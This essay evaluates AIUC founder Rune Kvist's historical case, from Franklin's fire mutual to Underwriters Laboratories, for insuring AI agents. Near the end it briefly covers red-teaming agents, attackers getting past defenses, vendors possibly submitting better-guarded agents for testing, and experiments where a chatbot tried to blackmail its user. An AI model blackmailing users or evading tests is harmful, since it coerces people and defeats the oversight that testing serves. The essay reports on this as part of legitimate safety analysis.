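# Rune Kvist's historical case for insuring AI: fire insurance, Underwriters Laboratories and car safety

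## What Kvist claims about fire, electricity and cars

Rune Kvist is the co-founder and chief executive of the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC). The start-up tests AI agents, programs that use a language model to carry out tasks with little supervision, and certifies them against AIUC-1, a standard it wrote. It also offers insurance against the harm they might do. Kvist attended Oxford and moved to the United States in 2022 to join the AI developer Anthropic as an early product hire, according to Konrad (2025), in *Can Insurance Help AI Startups Grow?* AIUC was founded in 2024, according to *Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company*, a page by Emergence, one of its investors. It launched publicly in July 2025 with $15 million from backers led by the investor Nat Friedman. In February 2026 the voice-software firm ElevenLabs (2026) announced that it was the first company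 to go live with a policy based on AIUC-1. AIUC had raised $40 million by September 2026, according to Neely (2026), in *AIUC $40m*, a short post that draws on an interview Kvist gave to Latent Space, but Neely does not make clear whether that is one funding round or the total.

Kvist bases his case for the business on history. He argues that insurers found ways to make houses, electrical goods and cars safer because they pay when houses burn and cars crash, and that they could now do the same for AI. He made the argument in July 2025 in *Underwriting Superintelligence*, an essay with his co-founders Rajiv Dattani and Brandon Wang. Trout, Dattani and Kvist repeat it in *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, written for the AI news site Transformer. Kvist also goes over it in a Cosmos Institute interview, *What Will You Build For*, and he and Dattani discuss it at length in a November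 2025 episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, also titled *Underwriting Superintelligence*.

Most of these accounts come from people with a stake in AIUC. Nathan Labenz, who hosts the podcast, invested in AIUC's first funding round and tells his listeners so. The Cosmos Institute's venture arm also backs AIUC. Cristian Trout, a policy researcher, was consulting for AIUC when the Transformer piece appeared. He has since become a research fellow there, as he discloses in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026). These ties don't make any date or figure wrong, but they may well affect which cases people tell.

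### How the incentive flywheel works

If a customer-service chatbot that a company sold to a bank leaks customers' account details, the company may have a legal duty to pay for the harm, which lawyers call liability. The company can pass that cost to an insurer in return for a regular fee, the premium. Underwriting is the insurer's process of deciding whether to take the risk, on what conditions and at what price. Once insured, the company may take less care because someone else will pay for the loss. Economists call this moral hazard, and because of it insurance on its own can make harm more likely. Insurers usually guard against this with conditions of cover, which are safety rules that apply only to their own customers.

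Kvist's scheme adds a standard, which is a written list of requirements for a product or company, and an audit, which is an outside check that the product or company meets them. Kvist calls the way these parts strengthen one another an "incentive flywheel", and Dattani explains it on The Cognitive Revolution. An insurer has to tell careful vendors from careless ones, so it needs a list of good practices. Someone independent has to check, because vendors could simply claim to follow the list. The audit result then affects the premium, much as a record of reckless driving does in car insurance. Vendors fix their faults to get cover and to lower its price. Insurers fund research, better standards and more rigorous auditors because they will have to pay for whatever those miss.

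Dattani also thinks the loop corrects itself. Nobody buys policies from insurers that demand too much or demand things unrelated to the risk, while insurers that demand too little have to pay the claims. Insurers also want their customers to grow, because premiums grow with them. Kvist likes to compare this to a racing driver, who wears a helmet and a seatbelt to take corners faster.

He offers the scheme as an alternative to both voluntary commitments by AI developers and top-down regulation. Kvist objects that a company describing its own security has "graded their own homework", whereas an insurer has a reason to enforce its customer's promises because it would lose money if they were broken. He criticizes regulation mainly for being slow. Trout and colleagues expect government rules either to stifle innovation by being too broad or to go out of date before they do much good. Kvist, who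 counts the economist Friedrich Hayek among his influences, told the Cosmos Institute that regulation "freezes yesterday's knowledge into law". He gives insurers a little too much credit for speed, since Dattani himself says that AI is moving faster than anything they have ever known.

Kvist's scheme also depends on the state. He says Gillian Hadfield, a scholar of AI governance, deserves more attention, and his design is close to what she calls "regulatory markets". In his summary, private bodies compete to set standards, carry out audits and price risk, while government oversees them and supplies the liability rules that make the market work. Such a substantial role for government fits poorly with the closing claim of Trout and colleagues that Franklin solved Philadelphia's fire crisis "not through regulation but through market incentives". *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens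 to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a similar mixture of public and private in model codes, the templates legislators work from. Insurers have a great deal of power over these codes' adoption, but they exercise it through public law. The codes have no legal force until a state or local government adopts them, which governments almost always do because insurers grade each community on how rigorously it enforces them and set prices accordingly.

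### The three precedents as Kvist tells them

Kvist's historical case starts with fire. On The Cognitive Revolution, he describes a fast-growing Philadelphia where houses were packed closer and closer together. One fire might destroy the entire city, so no single owner carried the whole risk. In 1752 Benjamin Franklin set up what Kvist calls the first fire insurance company in the country, the Philadelphia Contributionship. It was a mutual insurer, meaning that its policyholders owned it and shared its losses and surpluses. The company had to pay whenever an insured house burned, which gave it a financial reason to prevent fires. It therefore set rules on how far apart houses should stand and whether they could stand under large trees that lightning might hit, and it sent inspectors to check that people followed them.

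The versions differ slightly. Kvist says on the podcast that Philadelphia grew tenfold in a decade, while Trout and colleagues say it took a century, which is far more plausible. A more important difference is what the insurer, the Contributionship, did. Kvist says on the podcast that the company "created building codes", and he told the Cosmos Institute that such codes grew out of it. The Transformer piece doesn't mention codes. It says the Contributionship encouraged building in brick, spread fire-prevention practices and improved firefighters' equipment. A building code is normally a public law that binds everyone who builds, whereas rules that a company sets for its own policyholders are conditions of cover. The distinction matters in a crowded city because a fire that starts in an uninsured house can burn down the insured one next to it.

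Kvist says that around 1900 houses began burning down again, this time because of electricity. Insurers funded Underwriters Laboratories (UL), which researched the hazards, wrote safety standards for products and tested products against them. Its mark is still on light bulbs. This precedent is the closest to AIUC's work, since AIUC also writes a standard and certifies products against it.

For cars, Trout and colleagues start with the boom in demand after the Second World War. Insurers founded the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety in 1959, "nearly a decade before federal action". The institute rated how well cars protect people in a crash and lobbied for airbags, which Trout and colleagues say contributed to a 90% drop in deaths per mile over the twentieth century. They do not say how much it contributed. Dattani makes a stronger claim on the podcast, saying that insurers developed the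 crash testing that "led to airbags".

AIUC goes much further in its launch statement, printed in Insurance Journal (2025), claiming that every major technological leap in history, including flight and the internet, "was unlocked by private market insurance". Three cases could not establish that, even if all three were flawless. The narrower claim worth testing is that insurers reduced harm in these cases and could do so again.

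### Five premises

Kvist does not set the argument out formally, but it needs five premises:

1. Insurers lose money when harm occurs, so they want less of it.
2. They can measure the risk and put a price on it.
3. They can make safety conditions stick.
4. In the past, this reduced harm before government acted.
5. AI resembles those cases in the ways that matter.

The Philadelphia fire company is the main support for the first two. Insurers seem to have an obvious reason to want less harm, since an insurer that pays for burned houses gains when fewer of them burn. But an insurer can also reduce its losses by no longer covering the risk. Trout reports that some insurers have begun to exclude AI from their policies, and CSIS describes the industry as in retreat.

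The motive also depends on the law. An insurer that covers an AI company's liability pays only if a court ruling, or the threat of one, makes the company pay. In *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (September 2026), Dattani, Kvist and Trout concede that common-law liability is not enough as it stands, because courts are slow and poorly equipped for the job, and most cases end in settlements drafted by lawyers, without any expert inquiry into what went wrong. They propose a mutual insurer for the companies that build the most advanced AI. With those companies' own money at stake, it would enforce standards, have peers review incidents and pool safety research.

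Kvist concedes more about pricing than about anything else. He says on The Cognitive Revolution that insurers "do not know how to price the AI risk", and Dattani adds that a policy based on past losses would reflect AI as it was before large language models. Labenz points out that insurers are comfortable when they have a long record of losses that are mostly independent. They are much less comfortable when a single cause can trigger losses on many policies at once, or when a few incidents account for most of the damage. Kvist replies that nobody yet knows what the worst AI losses look like.

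In place of a loss record, AIUC uses red teaming, in which testers deliberately attack an agent and count how often it fails. An insurer can then estimate what each failure would have cost, because it already knows the cost of a data leak or a lawsuit. Kvist reports first-round failure rates of up to 25% on certain kinds of attack, and says that fixes often cut such rates by 90%. In the worst of those cases, about one attack in forty would still succeed. That is a real improvement in test results, but to set a premium an insurer must also know how often anyone will try such attacks on the agent in use, which the tests don't measure. For the most advanced systems, Trout and colleagues call sophisticated risk modelling the missing component, and they accept that insurers cannot effectively reward good behaviour without it.

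Kvist proposes that insurers start with AI losses in the millions or tens of millions of dollars, where incidents are frequent enough to provide data, and work up over time to tens of billions. For disasters larger than the market can carry, he looks to a government backstop, in which the state promises to cover losses above the amount that private insurers bear, as in American nuclear power.

UL is the best evidence that safety conditions can take hold, since it turned an insurer's concern into a mark on the product itself. With AI, Kvist expects corporate buyers to apply the pressure. A bank shopping for a chatbot would ask to see the vendor's AIUC-1 report, and a vendor without one might lose the sale. Kvist told Fortune (2025) that insurers "can often enforce" certain steps before a company gets its certificate. AI already has some precedent for this kind of pressure. In late 2023 Microsoft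 promised to cover customers against copyright claims arising from its Copilot tools, and Trout and colleagues recount that OpenAI, Adobe and others made similar promises within months, while smaller vendors bought insurance to match them. So a promise to pay can spread quickly through competition, though the Transformer piece gives no figures on whether the tools then infringed less copyright. Not every vendor welcomes the pressure. When Konrad asked start-up founders about AIUC at its launch, their responses ranged from optimism to talk of a "new racket".

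The claim that insurers got results before government did rests mostly on the example of cars. It is the only case where Kvist and his co-authors compare the date insurers started with the date of federal action and give a figure for the fall in harm. They give no before-and-after count of fires for Philadelphia or electrical goods.

Even a well-documented precedent cannot establish that AI resembles the older cases. Trout and colleagues write that AI is now where electricity and cars were when they first appeared, full of promise and peril, but nearly any new technology fits that description. A more useful comparison would cover whether losses are frequent enough to tally and strike one customer at a time, whether the thing an inspector approved stays the same afterwards, and whether the law makes anyone pay.

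### What a historical analogy can prove

If an insurer once reduced fires by setting conditions for its customers, that precedent proves that insurers can do this. It is worth having, because many people would not think of insurance as a safety measure. Proving that the mechanism will work again would also require knowing how often past attempts succeeded and failed, and what the mechanism needed to work.

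Kvist's three main cases are all successes, but he also told the Cosmos Institute that the credit-rating agency Moody's was a lesson from 2008 in how private companies can fail at governance. Dattani is even more cautious. When Labenz asked him about industries to learn from, he answered that none was perfect, "nor is there a perfect analogy for AI", and that AIUC was trying to combine lessons from many of them. This position is more careful than the launch statement and harder to refute, but it gives less reason for confidence, since practices that each worked in a different industry may not work when combined.

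Kvist's strongest reply to doubts about pricing is that someone is always underwriting the risk, even where there is no insurance. A hospital that deploys an AI system has already decided that the danger is acceptable, often with no particular skill in judging it. An insurer would only have to judge the danger better than the hospital does, which is much easier than judging it well. This argument does not depend on his historical examples.

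## Franklin's fire insurance company and the building rules of Philadelphia

The Philadelphia Contributionship grew out of the city's volunteer fire brigades. Benjamin Franklin had founded one of them, the Union Fire Company, in 1736, and around 1750 its members began planning to insure one another's houses. According to The Encyclopedia of Greater Philadelphia's *Philadelphia Contributionship*, they dropped the plan in 1751 because the group was too small to raise enough capital. By then other prominent Philadelphians had heard of the plan, and early in 1752 seventy-five of them signed the rules of the Contributionship, which they modelled on a London mutual.

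An owner who wanted cover paid ten shillings, and the company sent a surveyor. It gave this work to Joseph Fox and Samuel Rhoads, two of the city's leading master builders, who noted the building materials, the thickness of the party walls (the walls a house shares with its neighbours) and whether a trap door led to the roof, so that people could climb up to fight a chimney fire. The directors then decided whether to insure the house and at what rate. According to the Philadelphia Contributionship's *Surveying the Present*, an essay from the company's archive, owners of brick houses with nine-inch party walls and a door onto a railed roof paid the lowest rates, and owners of wooden houses with plastered wooden partitions paid the highest. A policy ran for seven years, after which the owner got the deposit back, less a share of the company's losses and expenses.

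The company wrote 143 policies in its first year and had no fires. In 1753 a house on Water Street burned, and the repairs cost £154, nearly a third of the company's assets. Each member lost about a quarter of their deposit, or five shillings and threepence per pound, according to *Insurance*, a local-history page that draws on Nicholas Wainwright's book about the company. The loss clearly illustrates Kvist's first premise, that insurers lose money when harm occurs, because the policyholders were the insurer.

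Kvist has the outline right but several details wrong. The country's first fire insurer was Charleston's Friendly Society, not the Contributionship. It started in 1735 and lasted until a great fire ruined it about five years later. London insurers had employed surveyors since the 1690s, so Philadelphia did not invent the inspections. The city had around 15,000 people in 1752, so tenfold growth in a decade would mean it had only 1,500 in 1742. A rule about how far apart houses should stand would have made little sense where neighbours shared walls, and the company graded the wall instead. Most of these errors are harmless, but the one about Charleston matters more because the first American fire insurer was ruined by the kind of event it insured against.

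### Who made the building rules

Kvist's claim that the company "created building codes" is a bigger problem. Philadelphia had public rules on building and fire long before it had an insurer. The colony passed *An act for preventing accidents that may happen by fire* in 1700 and *An act for regulating party-walls, buildings and partition-fences*, which applied only to Philadelphia, in its 1720–21 session. Its second section, now *53 P.S. § 16663* of the Pennsylvania Statutes, gave public "surveyors or regulators" the power to enter anyone's land, set out the foundations and fix the thickness of party walls. Philadelphia therefore had official wall inspectors three decades before Fox and Rhoads made their first survey. Franklin himself wanted more regulation. *Franklin's Philadelphia* recounts that in 1735 he urged the city to license chimney sweeps and hold them responsible for their work.

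The Contributionship often enforced rules that others had made. It refused to insure Mrs. Lydia Biddle's home because an unlawful wooden bakehouse adjoined it. It also refused to pay for fires that started when people stored gunpowder or heated pitch near the wharves, both of which were already illegal, according to PropertyCasualty360's *When insurers were the fire service* (2014). This supports a modest version of Kvist's argument, because the law had not stopped the bakehouse from being built, and the insurer gave the owner a second reason to pull it down.

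From 1768 the company would not survey a house outside the city until the owner had put iron rails and a trap door on the roof, and in 1769 it stopped insuring wooden buildings. The Encyclopedia of Greater Philadelphia credits this refusal with making brick row houses the norm. The refusal probably helped, but uninsured owners could still build in wood.

The insurers seem to have seen this themselves. In 1795, after twenty-six years of refusing wooden buildings, the Contributionship joined other companies in petitioning the city to ban them from crowded districts, according to The Philadelphia Contributionship's *Timeline*. In June 1796 the city enacted *An ordinance to prevent the erection of wooden buildings within certain limits*. Matthew Clarkson, the mayor who signed it, was also a trustee of another fire insurer. Kvist's claim to the Cosmos Institute that building codes grew out of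 the 1752 company is therefore partly right about this one ordinance. But the company Franklin founded eventually asked for the kind of regulation that Trout and colleagues say he managed without.

Insurers later did the same on a national scale, helping to spread building codes. In 1893 their trade body, the National Board of Fire Underwriters, took a building bill from the New York legislature, printed it as *An Act to provide for the construction, regulation and inspection of buildings* and recommended it to cities that lacked adequate rules. In 1905 it published its own model code.

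Fire insurers had less reason to push for rules that saved lives without saving buildings. A fire policy paid for the building, so a worker's death cost the insurer nothing. The chief engineer of Philadelphia's fire department proposed the first municipal fire-escape law in the United States, which the city passed in 1876 mainly because of deadly factory fires, according to The Encyclopedia of Greater Philadelphia's *Fire Escapes*. An AI insurer would likewise have less reason to push for rules against harms that its policies do not cover.

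### The ban on trees

The tree rule that Kvist mentions was real. The Historical Society of Pennsylvania's *Mutual Assurance Company (Green Tree) records* date it to a by-law of 1781, while the company's own timeline says policyholders voted for it in 1784. Kvist attributes the rule to lightning. The Library Company of Philadelphia's *Philadelphia Contributionship* traces it to a shade tree that caught fire and set a member's house alight, and other histories add that firefighters could not get their hoses around the branches.

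Many Philadelphians liked their trees, and some tried to get the Contributionship to repeal its rule against insuring houses that had them. When that failed, sixty-one men met at a coffee house in July 1784 and founded a second mutual, the Mutual Assurance Company, known as the Green Tree. It insured houses with trees for an extra charge. The Contributionship, the city's only fire insurer for thirty-two years, lost its monopoly because of the rule.

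The Green Tree then went seven years without a fire loss. This is weak evidence that the Contributionship had been too strict, because the period was short and the new company insured few houses. It sold only 64 policies in its first year and 11 in 1787. The Contributionship gave up the ban in 1810 and stopped asking for an additional deposit for trees in 1823.

This is close to Dattani's prediction that insurers who demand too much will lose their customers. An extra charge replaced a ban, and the stricter company gave way after a quarter of a century. But the customers left because they wanted to keep their trees, and they would have wanted to keep them just as much if the trees had been dangerous. The neighbours, whose houses a burning tree could also set alight, had no say in the owner's choice of insurer.

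The ban on wooden buildings also began as a private condition, but the insurers got the city to make it law, so owners in the restricted districts could no longer escape it by switching companies. It may have fared differently from the tree rule simply because wood was the greater danger. Still, an AI vendor who finds one insurer's safety conditions too expensive can look for a laxer insurer, just as the tree owners did. That is healthy if the conditions are useless but makes everyone less safe if they are useful, and in a young market nobody has the data to tell which is happening.

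### Ruined insurers and the factory mutuals

Fire insurance spread quickly after 1800, but large fires repeatedly bankrupted the companies that sold it. In 1835 a fire in New York's business district bankrupted 23 of the city's 26 local fire insurers. The Chicago fire of 1871 bankrupted 68 of the roughly 200 companies doing business there, and policyholders recovered only about 40% of what they were owed. A fire in Boston a year later bankrupted another 32. In *Shaped by Risk*, Dalit Baranoff describes how the surviving insurers adapted by spreading their policies over many cities and cooperating with one another. These changes made insurers safer but did not reduce the risk of buildings burning.

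Competition was a major cause of the failures. Baranoff explains that companies set their premiums by their short-term costs, while a fire that destroyed a whole district might come once or twice in a generation. A company that saved for such a fire had to charge more than its rivals in all the years without one. Insurers tried to fix this by agreeing on prices, and after two failed attempts local cartels succeeded in the 1880s. The cartels also pooled data and inspected property, and some charged owners more for defects such as missing fire doors. Kvist wants this kind of safety pricing, but it spread only once insurers had stopped undercutting each other. By 1906, nineteen states had passed laws against such price agreements. The higher prices did benefit customers. After the Baltimore fire of 1904 and the San Francisco earthquake and fire of 1906, insurers paid about 90% of what they owed.

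Philadelphia's mutuals did better than most. A fire in 1850 destroyed 354 buildings and brought the Green Tree 58 claims totalling $95,000, which it paid promptly out of a surplus of more than $400,000. It is harder to say how much insurers did to prevent such fires. The historian Mark Tebeau calls firefighters the first line of defence, and in 1803 a group of young Philadelphia artisans transformed firefighting by using hoses to connect the engines to the city's new water supply. Baranoff credits better construction and firefighting with ending the giant fires. Small fires remained common. *Fifty Years of a Civilizing Force* (Brearley, 1916), a history of the National Board with an introduction by the board's own general manager, counted about 1,500 fires a day in the United States.

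Factory mutuals, in which manufacturers insured one another against fire, may be Kvist's best case from this period, although he does not use them. Zachariah Allen, who owned a textile mill in Rhode Island, had spent money on protecting it from fire. When his insurer refused to lower his premium, he and other mill owners formed their own company in 1835. These New England mutuals accepted only well-protected mills, inspected them and later promoted automatic sprinklers. The mill owners who paid for the fires could also refit the buildings and turn away careless applicants. Because the mills stood apart, a fire in one seldom threatened the rest.

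Dattani, Kvist and Trout borrow much of this design in proposing a mutual for the most advanced AI developers. But it would have far fewer members than the mill owners' mutual, and one very large loss could exhaust everything its members had paid in.

### Pricing a risk that customers share

An example shows why an insurer can pay for thousands of house fires and still fail in a single night. Suppose it sells 10,000 policies, each with a 1% chance per year of a $100,000 loss. It should expect 100 claims a year, totaling $10 million. If the losses are independent, the standard deviation is √(10,000 × 0.01 × 0.99), or about 10 claims, so claims will total between $9 million and $11 million in about two years out of three. A premium of $1,300 per policy brings in $13 million, which will almost always cover the claims.

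Now suppose that all 10,000 customers rely on the same AI model, and one fault in it would cause all their losses at once. Each customer still has a 1% risk, and the average bill is still $10 million a year. But in 99 years out of 100 the insurer pays nothing, and in the remaining year it owes $1 billion, about 77 times its premium income. The insurer has a 90% chance of getting through its first ten years without a claim, but so does a rival that charges half as much, and the rival will win the customers in that time. Baranoff describes the same price competition in fire insurance, where the shared risk was a city block instead of an AI model.

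Spreading the policies helps, as it did after 1835. If ten models with independent faults each serve 1,000 of the customers, the worst likely year costs about $100 million, though a year that bad comes about once in ten. Real AI losses will be a mixture of isolated and correlated ones. A chatbot that gives one customer bad advice causes an isolated loss, whereas an attack that works on a popular model may work on hundreds of products built on it. GovAI's *Underwriting the Agent Economy* warns of correlated losses because so many AI agents depend on a few model providers, but argues that insurers could offer AI cover with limits in the billions by 2030 if the whole industry coordinates.

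Many insurers are now preparing to stop covering AI-related damage. State insurance commissioners have approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude it from corporate policies, CSIS reports, and more than 60 property and casualty insurers filed for such exclusions in 2026. Approval allows insurers to exclude AI but does not require them to. A few specialists are taking on risks that others exclude, much as the Green Tree did. The insurer CFC wrote explicit AI cover into seven product lines in June 2026, and Munich Re insures the performance of an AI mortgage-screening tool that it evaluated itself. But the specialists cover at most $25–50 million per customer, while AI lawsuits already run into the billions.

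Missing data is a large part of the problem. CSIS cites a 2025 assessment in which the Geneva Association, an insurance research body, found that generative AI fails three of nine standard tests of insurability: the size of the largest possible loss, the frequency of losses, and whether the insurer can see what its customer is doing. Dattani told The Cognitive Revolution that companies often write off their smaller AI losses, so insurers may never hear of them.

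Kvist's first answer is to use red-team results where loss records are missing, and the Contributionship's history supports him. In 1752 the company had no loss records and relied on two carpenters who knew how houses burn. Even in the 1880s, Baranoff writes, the science of fire insurance was in its infancy. A red team can do similar work to the carpenters' by finding the weak points of one product, but it will not show how many other products would fail on the same day.

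From 1839 the Contributionship required its surveyor to describe the adjoining building as well as the one he was surveying, and in 1858 the company subscribed to maps that showed the houses on every block. An AI insurer could do something similar by recording which model each customer uses and trying the same attacks on many products at once. According to CSIS, insurers often can't see which models their customers run, so no such record exists yet. This problem looks easier to fix than the lack of loss data.

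His second answer is to start by insuring losses in the millions and work up to larger ones. Insurers would learn a good deal about ordinary failures from frequent small claims, and they should collect that data. But the New York companies had also seen plenty of small fires before 1835. In the example above, years of claims from isolated errors would reveal nothing to the insurer about the fault that all its customers share.

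Kvist's model for insuring the largest losses is nuclear power. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, American reactor operators must carry insurance and take responsibility for an accident even if a supplier caused it. In return, the law caps their liability. Kvist puts the cap at $15 billion and says the government pays for anything above it. But insurers would cover less than this suggests, because most of the money below the cap would come from the reactor owners, who must all contribute after a serious accident at any one plant. Above the cap, the law leaves Congress to decide what to do. CSIS recommends that Congress prepare a similar scheme for catastrophic AI losses.

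A cap would make AI insurable, but it would weaken the reason for involving insurers. If the insurer in the example pays only the first $100 million of the shared failure, its expected cost falls from $10 million a year to $1 million, and the public takes on the other $9 million. The insurer therefore gains only a tenth as much from preventing that failure. A higher cap would keep more of the incentive but drive more insurers away. Requiring AI developers to pay into a common fund, as reactor owners must, would at least leave part of the cost with the companies best placed to prevent the failure.

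The main test of the nuclear scheme came in 1979, when a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The cleanup cost about $1 billion. The owner's property insurance paid about $300 million, and the rest came from the utility and its customers, other power companies, the federal government, and the states of Pennsylvania and New Jersey. Kvist and his co-founders are therefore wrong to claim in *Underwriting Superintelligence* that private insurance fully paid for the cleanup. Insurers did pay the claims of people who lived nearby, about $71 million including legal costs. Price-Anderson was meant to cover these claims, and the private insurance was enough to pay them.

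## Underwriters Laboratories and the testing of electrical products

In 1893 Chicago held a world's fair with 100,000 light bulbs in its Palace of Electricity, and fires kept breaking out in the cheap jute that covered the building. The city's fire insurers did not know whether the wiring was causing them. They turned to William Henry Merrill, a 24-year-old electrical engineer, according to the company history *Underwriters Laboratories Inc*. Merrill inspected the installations and began testing materials and components himself. UL Research Institutes' *Our History* notes that the fair ended without a major electrical fire, but a single fair is weak evidence that his inspections were the reason.

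Merrill stayed in Chicago, where two associations of insurers paid for a small laboratory above a fire patrol station. He had $350 of equipment and signed his first test report on March 24, 1894, according to Brady's *129 Years*. The laboratory became Underwriters Laboratories (UL). Kvist told The Cognitive Revolution that UL started from insurers "having data on what's going wrong". The insurers had data on claims but did not know the causes, so they hired Merrill to find them. UL is a better precedent for AI than Kvist's version suggests, because the insurers of 1893 also faced a technology they did not understand.

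### From sample to label

A manufacturer who wanted UL's approval sent in samples and paid for the tests. If a product passed, UL added it to a published list that insurers and building inspectors consulted. UL issued its first written standard, for tin-clad fire doors, in 1903. Because a good sample proves little about later units, UL began re-examining listed products in 1904, and in 1905 it started a label service for goods that needed more frequent inspection, according to Zippia's *UL company history timeline*. UL's inspectors visited the factories, and a manufacturer who cut corners could lose the right to use the label.

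Fees from manufacturers gradually replaced the insurers' money and seem to have covered UL's costs by about the time of the First World War. Insurers therefore paid for roughly the first two decades of UL's more than 130 years, though they kept a formal role in running it into the 1960s. In 1998 manufacturers put more than 14 billion UL marks on new products. A for-profit company has done the testing since 2012, and its shares now trade on the New York Stock Exchange.

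Manufacturers did not have to seek the label, but electrical goods were hard to sell without it. The US Supreme Court explained why in *Allied Tube & Conduit v. Indian Head* (1988), a case about the National Electrical Code, a model set of wiring rules that insurers, engineers and electrical companies had agreed on in 1897. Many state and local governments made the code law almost unchanged. UL would not normally list a product that violated the code, many insurers would not cover a building that violated it, and many contractors and distributors avoided such products. The code also requires "approved" equipment and leaves approval to the local inspector, who usually looks for a listing. From the 1970s the federal workplace-safety agency, OSHA, required employers to use equipment that a recognized laboratory had approved. Since 1988 OSHA has accredited those laboratories itself, including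 UL's competitors.

Scott Knowles, a historian of disasters, describes UL in *The Disaster Experts* (2011) as part of a private network of insurers, engineers and fire officials. They produced the technical knowledge but needed local governments to enforce it. Philadelphia's insurers had also needed government help in 1795, when they asked the city to ban wooden buildings.

Companies fight over a private standard once it has this much force. The Online Books Page's *More about Underwriters' Laboratories* records that one fuse manufacturer's case against UL led the federal Bureau of Standards to investigate the fire hazard of the manufacturer's fuses. In the *Allied Tube* case, makers of steel conduit, the piping that protects electrical wires, wanted to keep plastic conduit out of the code. They recruited 230 people to join the association that wrote the code and vote at its annual meeting,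 and won by four votes.

### Hair dryers and circuit breakers

Hair dryers offer unusually good figures from before and after a UL safety requirement. In the early 1980s they electrocuted more than a dozen Americans a year, mostly by falling into baths and sinks, and a dryer could kill even when switched off. UL's standard required protection for switched-off dryers from 1987 and for running ones from 1991. Deaths then fell to around one a year, according to figures the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) published in 2011, when it classed unprotected dryers as a substantial hazard. UL deserves much of the credit, but insurers had stopped funding it long before, and the pressure for the change came largely from the commission.

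Federal Pacific's circuit breakers are the best-known failure of UL certification. A breaker should cut the current when a wire carries too much. For decades, the company sold breakers with UL labels to American homes. In 1980 its new owner, Reliance Electric, disclosed that Federal Pacific had obtained UL listings by deception. The CPSC found that some of the breakers failed UL's tests, but it closed its investigation in 1983 without establishing how dangerous they were, because it could not afford to collect the data. In 2005 a New Jersey court found that the company had knowingly sold breakers that had not passed the tests their labels implied. UL's factory inspections had not stopped the deception. An AI vendor could cheat more easily, by submitting a more heavily guarded agent for testing than the one it sells.

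UL depends on manufacturers' fees, which could give it a reason to be lax. Ross Cheit, a political scientist, examined private and public standards for the same hazards in *Setting Safety Standards* (1990) and found the private ones stricter than their critics assumed. UL's standard for wood stoves, for example, covered how the stove performed, while the federal rule mainly required manufacturers to give buyers safety information.

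Kvist is right that insurers created UL and gave manufacturers an early reason to seek its approval. But UL later operated mostly as an independent tester backed by public law, so its later record is much weaker evidence of what insurers do on their own.

### How AIUC-1 works

AIUC-1 has 51 requirements in six domains: data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability, and society, which covers harms to outsiders, such as cyberattacks carried out with an AI's help. *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, AIUC's response to a consultation by the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators, gives the example of an agent that can issue refunds. The vendor has to show that the agent can use only approved payment tools, that its transactions have limits and that the system records each one. A tester then tries to make the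 agent issue a refund it should not.

An outside auditor checks the vendor's documents and safeguards, while AIUC runs the technical tests. The certificate lasts a year, with new tests every quarter. Schellman was the first authorized auditor, and others have followed, including Sensiba on a provisional basis. AIUC also revises the standard every quarter.

The list of certified products grew quickly in 2026. Fieldguide (2026), which makes software for auditors, announced its certification in May. KPMG (2026) followed in August with an in-house agent platform that had gone through more than 900 tests. *BlackLine Achieves AIUC-1 Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that BlackLine, an accounting-software firm, followed in November. In October, the AICPA, the American accountants' professional body, and AIUC announced a joint offering that combines AIUC-1 with SOC 2, the AICPA's widely used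 audit of a company's general security controls, according to The Professions Cloud's *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (2026). These developments are signs of demand, but they don't yet show that certified agents cause fewer losses than uncertified ones.

AIUC-1 also leaves much of the judgment to the buyer, whereas someone buying a toaster can simply look for the UL mark. Kvist told The Cognitive Revolution that the standard often doesn't specify exactly what a vendor should do and relies heavily on disclosure, so that a hospital and a retailer can each decide what they will accept. That is sensible for products with such different uses.

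### Testing a product that changes

Unlike a toaster that has passed UL's tests, an AI agent may change after testing, because the vendor can replace the underlying model, rewrite its instructions or connect it to new tools. In its response to the Financial Stability Board, AIUC lists all of these as changes that should trigger a targeted reassessment. Without one, customers could use an untested version of the agent for three months if the vendor switches models the day after a quarterly test.

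UL ran into this problem before AIUC existed. In *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2021), a letter to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, it wrote that its usual prescriptive approach was "not practical" for autonomous products. Its standard for them, UL 4600, asks the manufacturer for a "safety case", a structured argument with evidence that the product is acceptably safe in the conditions it is meant for. An independent expert reviews the argument. This method can cover a wider range of products than a fixed test, but it depends far more on the reviewer's judgment.

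Software is easier to retest than a physical product because a tester can rerun thousands of attacks after every update without visiting a factory. Kvist also expects good audits to become cheaper as AI improves. AIUC could tie the certificate to a particular version and suspend it whenever the vendor makes a major change. The quarterly testing schedule seems to come from ordinary audit practice rather than a technical limit.

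Attackers are harder to deal with than electrical hazards because they can study a defense and look for a way around it. Labenz raised this on the podcast, citing *The Attacker Moves Second*, in which human testers got past every defense they faced. Kvist often sees failure rates drop by 90% after fixes, but if the later rounds of testing mostly repeat the attacks that the vendor has just fixed, those drops will overstate how well the agent would resist someone who invents new ones. Kvist accepts that anyone can breach any system with enough effort, and says that when to stop testing is a judgment call.

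Like AI testers today, Merrill had to discover what was dangerous before he could write a standard. AIUC keeps a database of real incidents, such as an Air Canada chatbot that invented a refund policy, and adds findings from research, including experiments in which a chatbot tried to blackmail its user. This is a reasonable start, but UL had decades to refine its list of hazards, while AI testers have to keep up with new abilities that arrive every few months.

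### Who pays the tester

Lenny Zeltser, a cybersecurity executive, sets out the main objection to AIUC's business in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*. AIUC writes the standard, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that certification makes possible. It also accredits the auditors, and each vendor chooses its own auditor. The vendor also decides what to submit, because AIUC-1 does not define "AI agent". UL wrote standards, tested products and issued labels, but did not sell insurance.

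Dattani told The Cognitive Revolution that the companies AIUC certifies also suggest safeguards for the quarterly revisions of its standard. These companies know what works in practice, but they would gain from requirements that suit their own products, as the steel companies did.

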